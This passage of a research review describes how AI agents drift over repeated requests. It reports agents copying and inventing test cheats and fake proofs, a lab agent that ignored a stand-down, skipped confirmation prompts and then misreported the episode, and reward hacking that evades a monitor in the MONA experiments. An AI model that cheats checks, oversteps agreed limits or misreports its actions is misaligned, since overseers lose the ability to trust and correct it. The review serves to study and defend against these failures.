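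|---|---|
| No cheat and no acceptance rule | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| The acceptance rule only | 30 of 68 (44%) |
| A cheat, with no label and no acceptance rule | 54 of 84 (64%) |
| A cheat labelled accepted, with the acceptance rule | 81 of 84 (96%) |

The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little. But seeing a cheat was enough to make most agents cheat, and knowing how to win acceptance made many cheat without an example. When agents had both, almost all of them cheated.

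Approval also made warnings less effective. After an honest teammate pointed out the faulty test and the rule, 20 percent of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82 percent when the record showed it as accepted. Cheats may therefore spread mainly through exposure, while approval makes the damage hard to undo. The approval came from an automatic check, so the study doesn't show how agents treat approval from a human user. Still, Anthropic found a similar error in auto mode, which sometimes treated approval of one action as consent to another.

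Not all models behave this way. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, planted an approved cheat in a project and ran Claude Code on it 200 times. No run copied the cheat, which suggests a copying rate below about 1.5 percent in that setting. But no run removed it either, so an agent that doesn't copy a cheat may still leave it in place for later steps.

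Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but an agent can also start cheating on its own. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that were trying to prove mathematical statements for an automatic checker. One agent discovered that it could redefine the symbols in a statement to make it trivially true. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the false proofs while looking for good techniques. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

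### Splitting a ledger and putting it back

Laban and colleagues ran one of the most extensive tests of repeated requests outside software, in which models made an edit and then had to reverse it. The test covers 52 kinds of work, from accounting to music notation. In one task, the model splits an organization's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order, scoring 100 if the ledger is undamaged.

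| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | After 20 if every pair did equal damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 56 |

The last column shows what would happen if each pair of edits destroyed the same share of what was left as the first pair did. The models did better than that, so the damage kept growing but at a slower rate. Early scores were a poor guide to later ones. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits, at 91.5 and 91.1, but fell to 48.3 and 64.1 after twenty.

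The damage here came from a few severe errors scattered through the series, unlike the fifty cuts, which each removed the same small share of a report. Someone who checked every draft carefully would have had a good chance of noticing these errors, but checking only one draft in five could easily have missed one, and later edits would have built on it. Giving four of the models tools for reading files and running code made their scores 6 points worse on average.

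Tests on software may also make agents look more dependable than they are at other work. Of the 19 models, 17 could edit Python files with almost no loss, but even the best model reached that standard in only 11 of the 52 fields. Newer models will probably do better, but long professional jobs remain difficult. According to Snorkel AI, GPT-6.2 Astra leads Agents' Last Exam, a test of such jobs, with a pass rate of 47.5 percent. A pass rate can't show at which step a failed job went wrong.

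### Users who can change their minds

In all these tests, the researchers decided what the agent should do before it started. A real user would look at the search tool after the second request and might decide that Python was enough. They might also ask the agent to tidy the code, or notice that changes were taking longer and start again. The tests can't show how often people would do these things, so they may overstate the harm to users who pay attention. They also don't cover users whose goals gradually change because of what the agent has built.

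Of the 227 requests Shen and colleagues used, 110 corrected or overturned something the agent had already done. In the early rounds, agents passed 43 percent of requests that only added something, 32 percent of those that corrected something and 25 percent of those that overturned an earlier decision. A user who changes direction may therefore need to check the result more carefully than one who keeps adding features. But the researchers wrote the corrections and reversals in advance, so every agent received the same ones whatever it had built.

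They propose a more flexible test in which a second AI system looks at the agent's current program before writing the next request. Each request would then depend on the agent's work so far, but the second system would still be working toward a fixed target program, which a user may not have. To find out whether users end up with something they would have refused, researchers would have to ask them at the start what they wanted and what they would not accept, let them direct the work themselves, and then show them the result beside their first answer.

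## What records of deployed assistants show

In records of ordinary use, unlike in these tests, people chose their own goals, and some came back to say they regretted the result.

### A week of conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1,499,397 conversations, a random sample of one week's consumer traffic on Claude.ai in December 2025. To protect privacy, nobody read them. A small model discarded those with little bearing on the question, such as routine coding, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each one from "none" to "severe" on several scales.

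The study concerns individuals, not the society-wide loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear. It defines a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't true to their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could distort her beliefs by convincing her that the forest is worthless scrub. It could distort her value judgment by pressing her to rank the economy above wildlife when she doesn't really think that. Or it could distort her action by drafting a public comment that she sends even though it misstates her position. Taking advice doesn't count as disempowerment by itself, and neither does losing a skill such as navigating by the stars.

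It is rarely possible to tell from a transcript what a person values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured *potential*, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could have one of these effects. On the scale for actions, a user who asks "should I send this now?" counts as mild, one who regularly asks what to do about significant decisions as moderate, and one who hands over many decisions in different parts of life as severe. Anthropic, where two of the study's four authors worked when they wrote it, gives these approximate rates.

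| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software.

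The severe rates are rough estimates. When one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74 percent of the time and came within one level 96 percent of the time. But for beliefs, moderate cases are about five times as common as severe ones. If the model had rated one in ten moderate cases as severe, those mistakes would make up more than half of the severe total.

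Sharma and colleagues also looked for four conditions that might raise the risk. About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, and 1 in 1,200 showed severe emotional attachment to the assistant. In 1 in 2,500, the user depended severely on it for daily life, and in 1 in 3,900, the user treated it as a supreme authority. The more severe the condition, the more often the conversation had the potential to distort something. The same model rated both the condition and the potential for distortion from the same transcript, so part of that link may come from how it rated them.

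### Asking what to do, and asking again

The conversations about actions contain the pattern closest to a series of approved requests. A user asks what to do, Claude supplies a complete plan or message, and the user answers "perfect" and returns for the next instruction. In one group of conversations, Claude wrote users' romantic messages word for word over 50 to 100 or more exchanges and advised them how many hours to wait before sending them. Users seldom objected. Anthropic points out that Claude wasn't steering these users, because they asked for the scripts.

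These requests mostly didn't grow more serious as the conversation went on. Users came back with each new decision and handed that one over to Claude too. Conversations with the potential to distort beliefs usually did escalate. A user voiced a suspicion, Claude confirmed it, and the user built a larger suspicion on it. Only the second pattern fits a causal slippery slope, but steady requests can also add up to a large change, as the fifty cuts did. After a hundred messages drafted by Claude, the recipient may know very little about the sender.

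To find actual harm, Sharma and colleagues searched for signs that users had adopted a false belief or acted against their own values. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations, or about 720, and of distorted actions in 0.018 percent, or about 270. In the second group, people had sent messages written by Claude to partners, former partners or relatives, and then wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". The true numbers are probably higher, because the count includes only users who returned to the same conversation and complained. But people also regret messages they wrote themselves, so regret doesn't prove the assistant caused the mistake.

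### Good ratings and later regret

Claude.ai users can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues analyzed 563,612 rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025, of which 79.8 percent had a thumbs up. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, value judgments or actions had a higher proportion of thumbs up.

Users' ratings were lower where the transcript contained signs that their value judgments or actions had gone wrong. These signs often included expressions of regret, and people who have just said they regret something will naturally give a poor rating, so the lower ratings may not be independent evidence of a change of heart. Users who had adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations above average, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

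These ratings are directly relevant to whether an assistant should judge each request alone. An assistant that does so needs some way to tell whether its answer served the user, and the obvious measure is the user's immediate approval. If people especially like the kinds of answers they may later regret, relying on approval will lead the assistant to favor those answers. The evidence would be stronger if the same users had also rated a more cautious answer to the same question, but nobody has those ratings.

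Companies also use people's preferences to train models, often through a *preference model* that scores possible answers. Sharma and colleagues tried one on 360 invented conversations in which a user invited Claude to take over. Picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers did not much change how likely Claude was to accept. So this kind of training might not make the problem worse, but it wouldn't correct it.

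In one of these conversations, a tired user who hadn't eaten lunch and had a report due at five asked Claude to "just decide". The preference model scored a list of orders well above an answer that gave the same advice but left the choice to the user. That seems right for one bad afternoon. If the user had made the same request every day for three months, leaving the choice to them might be better, but the preference model's score was based on only one conversation.

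### What happens over months

In the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 had come out shortly before, but the increase took several months, so the new models can't fully explain it. Personal topics became more common, but the rates also rose within those topics. The people giving ratings may also have changed. As models make fewer basic mistakes, users have fewer to complain about, so other kinds of conversation become a larger share of what they rate.

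Sharma and colleagues couldn't link conversations by the same person, so the trend doesn't show that anyone became more dependent. If a user asked an assistant once a week whether to answer a friend's message, and after six months no longer answered anyone without asking, all 26 conversations might still count as mild.

A sample of conversations also doesn't show how many people are affected. Suppose every user has 300 conversations a year, and 1 in 1,300 conversations has severe potential to distort beliefs. If those conversations are spread randomly across users, about 21 percent of users will have at least one in a year. If instead some users have only conversations of this kind and everyone else has none, 1 user in 1,300 is affected, 300 times a year.

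*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes users who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots in hundreds of conversations within months. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation tended to be more than twice as long. The logs can't show whether such messages kept people talking or whether people who were already attached talked more. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) explains that logs are more realistic than experiments but aren't designed to establish causes.

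Records of ordinary users suggest that most people's habits change little. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024. Individuals' messages became only 6 to 10 percent more complex, and users completed at most 2 percent more of their tasks. Changes in the user population as a whole were about three times as large, because new users behaved differently from earlier ones. The rise in Anthropic's data could have a similar cause. But the study measured such things as topics, sentence length and task completion, and a person could hand over more and more decisions without changing any of those.

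*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) studied 7,955 people who used a free chatbot service in 2023 and 2024. Users settled into a way of phrasing requests within a few sessions, and wording from those early sessions recurred 5 to 50 times more often than would otherwise be expected. They began to experiment again when they switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Neither study measured how much people deferred to the assistant. If people get into the habit of asking what to do as quickly as they settle into a way of phrasing requests, an assistant that waits for signs of a gradual change could easily miss the habit forming.

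### Skills and dependence

Experiments can test whether help from AI causes a loss of skill. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three, with 1,222 participants in all. In the first two, people worked on fraction problems for about 15 minutes, and some could get the answers from GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

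| | Solved afterwards, had used AI | Solved afterwards, no AI | Skipped, had used AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect because Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems. This removed weak solvers from the group without AI but not from the group that could copy answers. In the second experiment, they screened people with a test beforehand. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

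In the second experiment, 61 percent of the people with AI said they had mainly asked it for answers. They later solved 65 percent of the problems, while those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76 percent, almost the same as people who never had AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the difference may be due as much to the people as to how they used it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found something similar with logic puzzles. People asked for help more often when it was cheaper, and those who asked did worse once help was no longer available. Their later skill was more closely linked to how much of the reasoning they had still done themselves than to how often they had asked.

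These experiments are evidence of a modest loss right after one session, perhaps because people who copy answers get less practice. They can't show whether the loss builds up over many sessions. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) covers four weeks in which people discussed news items with an AI. They came to question the AI less and agree with it more, and they got worse at spotting fake items without help, though not at recognizing real ones.

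The evidence on emotional dependence is weaker. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes a randomized trial by OpenAI and MIT that assigned people to a text chatbot or one of two voice versions, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports the weekly results, in which none of these assignments had a significant effect on dependence. People who used the chatbot for longer each day were slightly more dependent, by 0.03 points on a five-point scale per standard deviation of daily use, after adjusting for their earlier dependence. But they chose how long to use it, so dependence may have led to longer use.

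*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed 439 people and found that sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted lower well-being, apparently because users had less contact with other people. The main analysis recorded zero use for 108 people who had given up chatbots. If some of them stopped because their lives had improved, that alone would help produce the result. Attachment to a chatbot doesn't always grow. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) cites an earlier study in which people had seven short conversations with a chatbot over three weeks, and liked it and confided in it less as time went on.

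### Who set the goals

An assistant can also supply parts of the goal itself. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in 638 conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. Its method, CoTrace, treats a goal as a desired outcome plus a set of checkable requirements. A day's itinerary for Manhattan is an outcome, and "include a rest stop after lunch" is a requirement. A language model lists the requirements and traces each one to the messages that proposed or led to it. If the assistant asks a question and the user's answer becomes a requirement, the assistant gets some of the credit.

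Assistants accounted for 11 to 26 percent of the goal-shaping, depending on the type of task. They rarely influenced the overall aim and contributed much more to the details. In data analysis, they eventually introduced more requirements than the users did. They also influenced what users asked for. When Kim and colleagues examined a small sample of such requests, 60 percent were reactions to something the assistant had produced. A user who had received a different first draft would probably have asked for different changes.

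Vague requests leave more decisions to the assistant. In simulations, the assistant's share of the requirements rose from 31 to 70 percent when the simulated user gave only loose directions. For example, a user who asks for a "tighter" report leaves more to the assistant than one who asks for 5,000 words and says which sections to keep.

In real conversations, agents introduced only 5 to 18 percent of the requirements, compared with 33 to 47 percent for chat assistants. Kim and colleagues take this to mean that agents do less to shape goals. But CoTrace assigns credit based on the dialogue, so an agent that chooses a data format without mentioning it could affect everything that follows and get little or no credit. When simulated agents had to send a message before each action, the share of requirements they introduced rose from 24.5 to 42.9 percent. Some of that increase may have come from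 agents stating choices they would otherwise have made silently.

Kim and colleagues also asked ten people to plan a trip with an assistant, rate who had contributed what, and rate it again after seeing the CoTrace analysis. Nine noticed something they had missed. One agreed with the final plan but realized that they "didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". On a five-point scale, participants lowered their ratings of their own contribution to carrying out the work by 1.8 points on average. Their ratings of who had shaped the goals moved in both directions and changed little on average. The study is therefore better evidence that people misjudge who did the work than that they underestimate how much an assistant influences what they want. The participants may also have adjusted their answers to match the scores they were shown.

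### "Continué"

An agent can take a series of steps because of one misunderstood word. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes how this happened at a university laboratory that used six AI agents. The main agent, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, could execute any command on its computer. Its instructions were to ask first about anything uncertain, but also to "be resourceful before asking".

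The head of the laboratory asked two agents about a new software tool. The main agent recommended installing it immediately. The other, an oversight agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, objected that nobody had checked the tool's security or shown a need for it. The head agreed not to install it, the oversight agent told the main agent to stand down, and the main agent acknowledged the message.

Six hours later, the head forwarded a social media thread about the same tool for discussion, then asked whether there were any insights from the day. The agent described a real configuration problem and presented the tool as the solution. The head replied "continué", meaning "keep talking". The agent answered that it would install the tool "with your approval", began at once, and tried five things over the next nine minutes.

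| What the agent tried | What happened |
|---|---|
| Installing the tool in the project | It stopped at a request for confirmation |
| The same, with an option that skips confirmation | It added 107 components and overwrote the list of the agent's 17 existing skills |
| Installing a package for the whole computer | It succeeded |
| Setting up access to online services | It failed because the computer couldn't find the program |
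| Installing system software as administrator | The computer refused permission |

The head then noticed and told the agent to stop. The agent had looked for a workaround at each obstacle without asking again whether it should install anything. Even if "continué" had meant yes, it would hardly have covered administrator access.

The logs of this one incident show that an agent can acknowledge a refusal, take an ambiguous word as permission six hours later and go further with each failure. They don't show how often this happens. They also can't establish whether the forwarded thread caused it, because the agent already favoured the tool, its instructions conflicted, and nothing checked its commands. Cuadros and Maiga note that one of them built the system and took part in the incident, so they relied on logs for the facts. The agent's own account would have been less reliable, since it first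 reported the episode as a failed installation caused by missing software.

The stand-down was only a message in the agent's history, and nothing blocked a later command that contradicted it. Cuadros and Maiga conclude that refusals of this kind should become rules that the computer enforces. They also recommend a full check of the system after an incident. The oversight agent found and removed the computer-wide package the next day but missed the 107 components and the overwritten list, which a detailed review found only days later.

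## Ways to keep track of a whole series

The laboratory's agent could ignore the instruction to stand down because no part of the system checked new commands against that instruction. To keep track of a series, someone has to choose what to compare each new step with and how large a difference to report.

### Three baselines

A version of this problem arises in *reinforcement learning*, which trains an agent by rewarding it for what it does. An agent rewarded for carrying a box across a room may break a vase on the way because nobody specified that it shouldn't. One remedy is to subtract a penalty for how much the agent has changed its surroundings. Measuring that change requires a baseline to compare the surroundings with. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares three baselines in tiny simulated worlds made of squares.

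The simplest baseline is the starting state, but using it penalizes the agent for changes that other people cause. In one test, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Once the customer ate the sushi, nobody could restore the starting state, so some agents took the dish off the belt to avoid the penalty.

Another baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But in a second test, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase that was about to fall off a belt. Without the agent the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counted as a change, and some agents put the vase back on the belt after collecting the reward.

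The third baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Each change then counts once, when it happens, and the agent gains nothing by reversing its own good work. This comparison can miss delayed harm. An agent that puts a vase on the belt hasn't broken anything yet, and by the time the vase falls, the agent's latest action makes no difference. Krakovna and colleagues dealt with this by projecting both versions of the world forward and comparing the results, but their method still missed harm that doing nothing would also cause. If a car on a winding road would crash whenever the agent driving it did nothing, the crash would spill any coffee in the car, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling the coffee while driving.

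### Counting what is no longer possible

They also needed a way to measure the distance from the baseline. An obvious measure is whether the agent can still get back to it, but that gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Their alternative, *relative reachability*, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach every possible state:

penalty = (1/*N*) × Σ max(reachability from the baseline − reachability now, 0),

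where *N* is the number of states and the sum covers all of them.

Suppose a room has two vases, which the agent can break but not mend. The room has four possible states: both intact, only the left one intact, only the right one intact, and both broken. All four are reachable at the start. Breaking one vase leaves two states reachable, for a penalty of 2/4, and breaking both leaves one, for a penalty of 3/4.

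In a test where a box blocked the way, agents with the simpler measure pushed it into a corner, where it was permanently stuck. Agents with relative reachability took a slightly longer route and left the box where they could still move it. Relative reachability combined with the third baseline avoided every fault the tests were designed to reveal. But the method required calculating whether each state could be reached from every other, which is impractical in environments much larger than the small ones tested.

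Later work left the choice of baseline unsettled. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, pointed out that doing nothing isn't always safe, for example when the agent is driving on a motorway. In another of their examples, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. Under the third baseline, the agent is penalized for that future damage when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't offset the penalty. Reversing an earlier step is good in this case but bad in the case of the rescued vase, and Lindner and colleagues concluded that researchers needed a new baseline that could distinguish the two. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) uses the baseline to filter out events the agent didn't cause, but leaves open how to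 choose it.

Researchers have mostly studied side effects in language-model agents by testing the agents rather than by training them to avoid side effects, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026). Older work focused on small simulated worlds, but *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) penalizes a language-model agent for departing from a cautious default action and raises the penalty after something goes wrong.

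### The shrinking report again

The three baselines give different results even for a word count. Suppose a user gives an assistant the 10,000-word report, deletes a 1,500-word appendix herself and then asks for five successive cuts of 2 percent each. The draft then has 7,683 words.

| Baseline | Words in the baseline | Loss so far |
|---|---|---|
| The report at the start | 10,000 | 23% |
| The report if the assistant had done nothing | 8,500 | 10% |
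| The report if the assistant had skipped the last cut | 7,840 | 2% |

The first figure helps the user see whether the report is getting too short. The second is a fairer measure of how much the assistant has removed. The third is the comparison she already makes each time she approves a draft.

If nobody else edits the report, the first two baselines are the same. A limit of 5 percent per step never triggers, however many cuts the user requests. A limit of 20 percent from the original triggers at the twelfth request, which would bring the total loss to 21.5 percent. The third baseline did well in the simulated worlds partly because the agent's training added up all the penalties, so fifty small changes would have been penalized fifty times. A limit on each step doesn't add up the changes.

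The alarm may be false, since the user may have wanted a very short report all along. The assistant can't tell from the word count, so it should ask the user, which takes only a few seconds, rather than refuse.

After the user says yes, the assistant has to decide which draft to measure later cuts against. If it uses the newly approved draft each time, it will ask again at the 24th, 36th and 48th requests. At the 48th it would report a loss of 22 percent, although the report would be 62 percent shorter than the original. The user would be repeating the original mistake of comparing each draft only with the last approved one, but in larger steps. If the assistant instead keeps measuring against the original and asks at losses of 20, 40 and 60 percent, it interrupts at the 12th, 26th and 46th requests. It then asks only three questions in fifty requests, and reports the full change each time.

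Any such limit only catches changes in what it measures. An assistant that replaced every caveat with a cheerful sentence of the same length would never trigger a limit on words. Relative reachability wouldn't help much either. In the version that counts only permanent losses, the penalty for all fifty cuts is zero if the assistant has saved every draft, because the user can return to any of them, however far the series has drifted.

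### OpenAI's rule on scope

In September 2025, OpenAI added a detailed rule for longer jobs to its *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how it wants its models to behave. The company's *Model Release Notes* list no change to the rule between then and August 2026. The rule requires the assistant and the user to share an understanding of the *scope of autonomy*, which covers which smaller goals the assistant may pursue, which side effects are acceptable (such as spending money or using private data), and when the assistant must stop and ask.

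In the document's example, a user asks an assistant to book an entire business trip from San Francisco to London, including a hotel near Canary Wharf. The assistant first replies that it will look for non-stop flights, reserve three nights, spend no more than $4,000 in total and finish within 24 hours. Once the user has corrected or approved these terms, the assistant can make the bookings without asking about each one.

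The assistant may not go beyond the agreed scope, even when that seems to be in the user's interest. It has to explain the problem and ask for a wider scope. OpenAI wants the terms in a structured record, with fields such as the permitted tools, the maximum cost and the latest time, so that software can enforce them. This is close to what Cuadros and Maiga recommended after the laboratory incident. Every scope also needs a shutdown timer, after which the assistant stops until the user confirms a new scope. Any other agents the assistant brings in must work under the same terms.

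The rule includes a warning against making the scope too narrow. Users who have to confirm trivial actions repeatedly may start confirming everything out of habit, as some testers in Anthropic's trial may have done. But a broad agreement at the start doesn't guarantee good judgment later, as Yan found with people who set rules in advance.

The rule is also easier to apply to the London trip than to the report. The trip is one job with many steps, whereas the report involves fifty small jobs, and each cut is within the scope of its own request. Under another rule in the *Model Spec*, a later instruction replaces an earlier, conflicting one from the same person. Taken literally, this means that a user who said "no shorter than 6,000 words" and later asks for a cut to 5,900 has dropped the limit. But the assistant should also consider what the user intends and take care when a message may contain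 a mistake, so a short question about the old limit would be consistent with the document.

It isn't clear how well models follow the rule. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a target, usually up to three months ahead of the company's models, and lists "tracking intent over time" among the skills that more autonomous systems will need. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested models on 596 short conversations, and GPT-5.4 Thinking complied in 87 percent of them. But this public test covers only text conversations, and OpenAI uses separate internal tests for its agents, so the 87 percent is little evidence about whether an agent keeps to a budget.

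### Budgets for money, access and permanent changes

A limit of $500 per purchase doesn't prevent an agent from spending $10,000 across twenty purchases. A running budget caps the total, provided that something outside the agent records every payment, including those made by other agents working for it. The budget also has to count future commitments. A $30 monthly subscription takes only $30 from this month's budget but costs $360 over a year. Renewing the budget automatically can bring the problem back, since an allowance of $50 a day permits $18,250 a year.

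Keeping track of access requires a running list of all the permissions still in force, not just those granted today. Suppose a user lets an assistant read her bank statements for one job and send email for another. Each permission was sensible, but together they allow the assistant to email her bank details to someone, which she never considered. Permissions that expire at the end of each job can't build up like this, although the user will have to grant some of them again.

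A budget for irreversible changes is harder to design. If it allows five irreversible commands, a command that deletes one file counts as much as one that deletes a thousand. Relative reachability was meant to correct this same fault. A better budget would count the files, or weight them by how much the user would miss them, but someone would have to supply the weights. An assistant can also keep an exact count and still miss the indirect damage, like the official with a perfect total of canal area in Louisiana.

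### When to stop and ask

A checkpoint can come after a fixed time or a fixed amount of change. Time is simple to measure but may have little to do with how much has changed. A weekly checkpoint works acceptably for someone who requests one cut a day, because the report will have lost 13 percent by the seventh cut. Someone who makes all fifty requests in an afternoon will finish days before the first checkpoint. A checkpoint based on change avoids this problem but needs a measure that matters to the user. Using both limits, and stopping at whichever comes first, helps when the assistant has chosen the wrong measure.

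The content of the question matters as much as its timing. A user can easily click through "Shall I continue?" without thinking, whereas "The report is now 21 percent shorter than your original, and the section on risks has gone" lets them judge the changes so far.

A plan lets the user judge the whole series before it begins, and Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single actions. OpenAI says GPT-5.4 Thinking can also show a plan at the start, so that users can redirect it while it works. But when a user asks for one cut at a time, there is no plan to approve, and she may not know what length she wants until she has seen some shorter drafts. Philosophers who defend planning face the same difficulty, since a stopping point chosen at the start is partly a guess. After the third identical request, the assistant could ask whether she has a final length in mind. Even a rough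 answer, such as "somewhere around 6,000 words", would let it treat the remaining cuts as one job with a defined scope.

The assistant must then remember the answer. OpenAI warns that when a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the system drops parts of it, keeping the newest and most relevant material first. A limit the user set at the beginning could disappear, perhaps without her knowing, while her fortieth request for a cut remains. Storing her exact words separately prevents that, and Hossain and colleagues' Consent Ledger displayed the original restriction above every decision for a similar reason. A paraphrase would be riskier, because "keep the caveats" can easily become "keep the main points" after a few rounds of summarizing.

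An assistant can also give too much weight to a user's old remarks, like the assistant that kept bringing up a user's comment about poor sleep. It helps to show the user when she set a limit and let her change it immediately.

### Steps that can be undone

OpenAI also tells its models to minimize side effects and to prefer steps that are easy to reverse, especially ones they can reverse without the user's help. Before an irreversible step, the assistant should consider making a backup or doing a trial run. In one example, a user asks it to unsubscribe her from newsletters she doesn't read and delete six months of promotional emails. In the recommended reply, the assistant offers to show her the list first and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. OpenAI wants these considerations weighed against finishing the task quickly and well, so the assistant doesn't always have to choose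 the most reversible option.

Reversible steps make mistakes easier to fix, but only if somebody notices them in time. A backup kept for thirty days doesn't help with a mistake the user discovers on day forty. Some effects can't be reversed at all, such as a colleague having read an email. And as the spreadsheet example showed, a choice can stay reversible in principle while reversing it becomes too much work to be worthwhile. An assistant that relies on being able to undo things should therefore keep an estimate of how much work that would now take. Easy reversal can also make people less careful, because checking each change seems unnecessary when any one of them can be undone.

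### Rewarding one step at a time

All these methods add a check to an existing assistant, whereas *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) changes how developers train one. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) were concerned about *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of steps that its designers wouldn't want. Each step may look harmless, and an overseer may not understand how the steps fit together.

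Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such strategies because an early step gets credit for the rewards that follow it. An agent chooses each action to maximize

reward now + expected later rewards.

With MONA, the agent instead maximizes

reward now + the overseer's approval of this step.

The overseer approves each step based on a prediction of how useful it will be in the long run. The agent can still learn to take steps whose benefits come much later, but only if the overseer can see why they would help. Training gives the agent no reason to set up a later reward in a way the overseer doesn't understand.

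Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods on three tasks. The first two used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, and the third used a simple agent on a grid.

| Task | What agents learned from ordinary training | What agents learned with MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | To write correct but very easy tests, which poor programs could pass | To write more useful tests and better programs |
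| Summarize a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide using only the summary | To hint at nationality through the tone of the summary | To decide without using nationality |
| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | To block the camera and push in two boxes | To push in one box |

In the programming task, both methods used the same rewards for each step. Agents from ordinary training earned higher measured rewards, but their programs did worse on a separate set of good tests. In the loan task, the researchers arranged the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. One agent's summary described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality didn't flag it. MONA agents scored about as well as possible without knowing nationality.

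Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, uses the original project's released data to report results for the camera task. A small neural network blocked the camera in 91.5 percent of runs after ordinary training and in none after MONA. With MONA, it did what the designers wanted 99.9 percent of the time.

These tasks are small and artificial, and each was designed to make a particular kind of cheating possible. They show that the method can work, but they are much weaker evidence of how it would perform on a month of office work. In the camera task, agents did better when the overseer's predictions were accurate, though even quite noisy predictions could produce good behaviour if the agent looked a few steps ahead. When it looked too far ahead, the cheating returned.

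Cheating also returned when approval depended on results. In one version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model finish each application and used its score as the approval for the summary. The agent learned to hint at nationality again, because the fixed copy responded to the hints. The overseer therefore has to approve a step because it looks like a good idea, not because it earned a high score.

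### What MONA costs

An agent trained this way won't learn excellent strategies that its overseer can't recognize. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a blunder and later thought it was brilliant. An overseer who predicted the value of each move would probably have discouraged it.

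MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. An agent could still flatter a user in one reply or, in the programming task, write a program that recognized the expected tests and returned memorized answers. Developers must therefore make each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate, which might mean very small steps for a very capable agent. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because people could still detect and correct most of the cheating.

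Good foresight may be hard to supply. Heath replaced the perfect overseer in the camera task with simple models that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it did what the designers wanted only 11.9 percent of the time. Heath trained the agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most versions only once. The agents may have avoided cheating because they hadn't learned to do much, so the result suggests that supplying good foresight is difficult but doesn't show how difficult.

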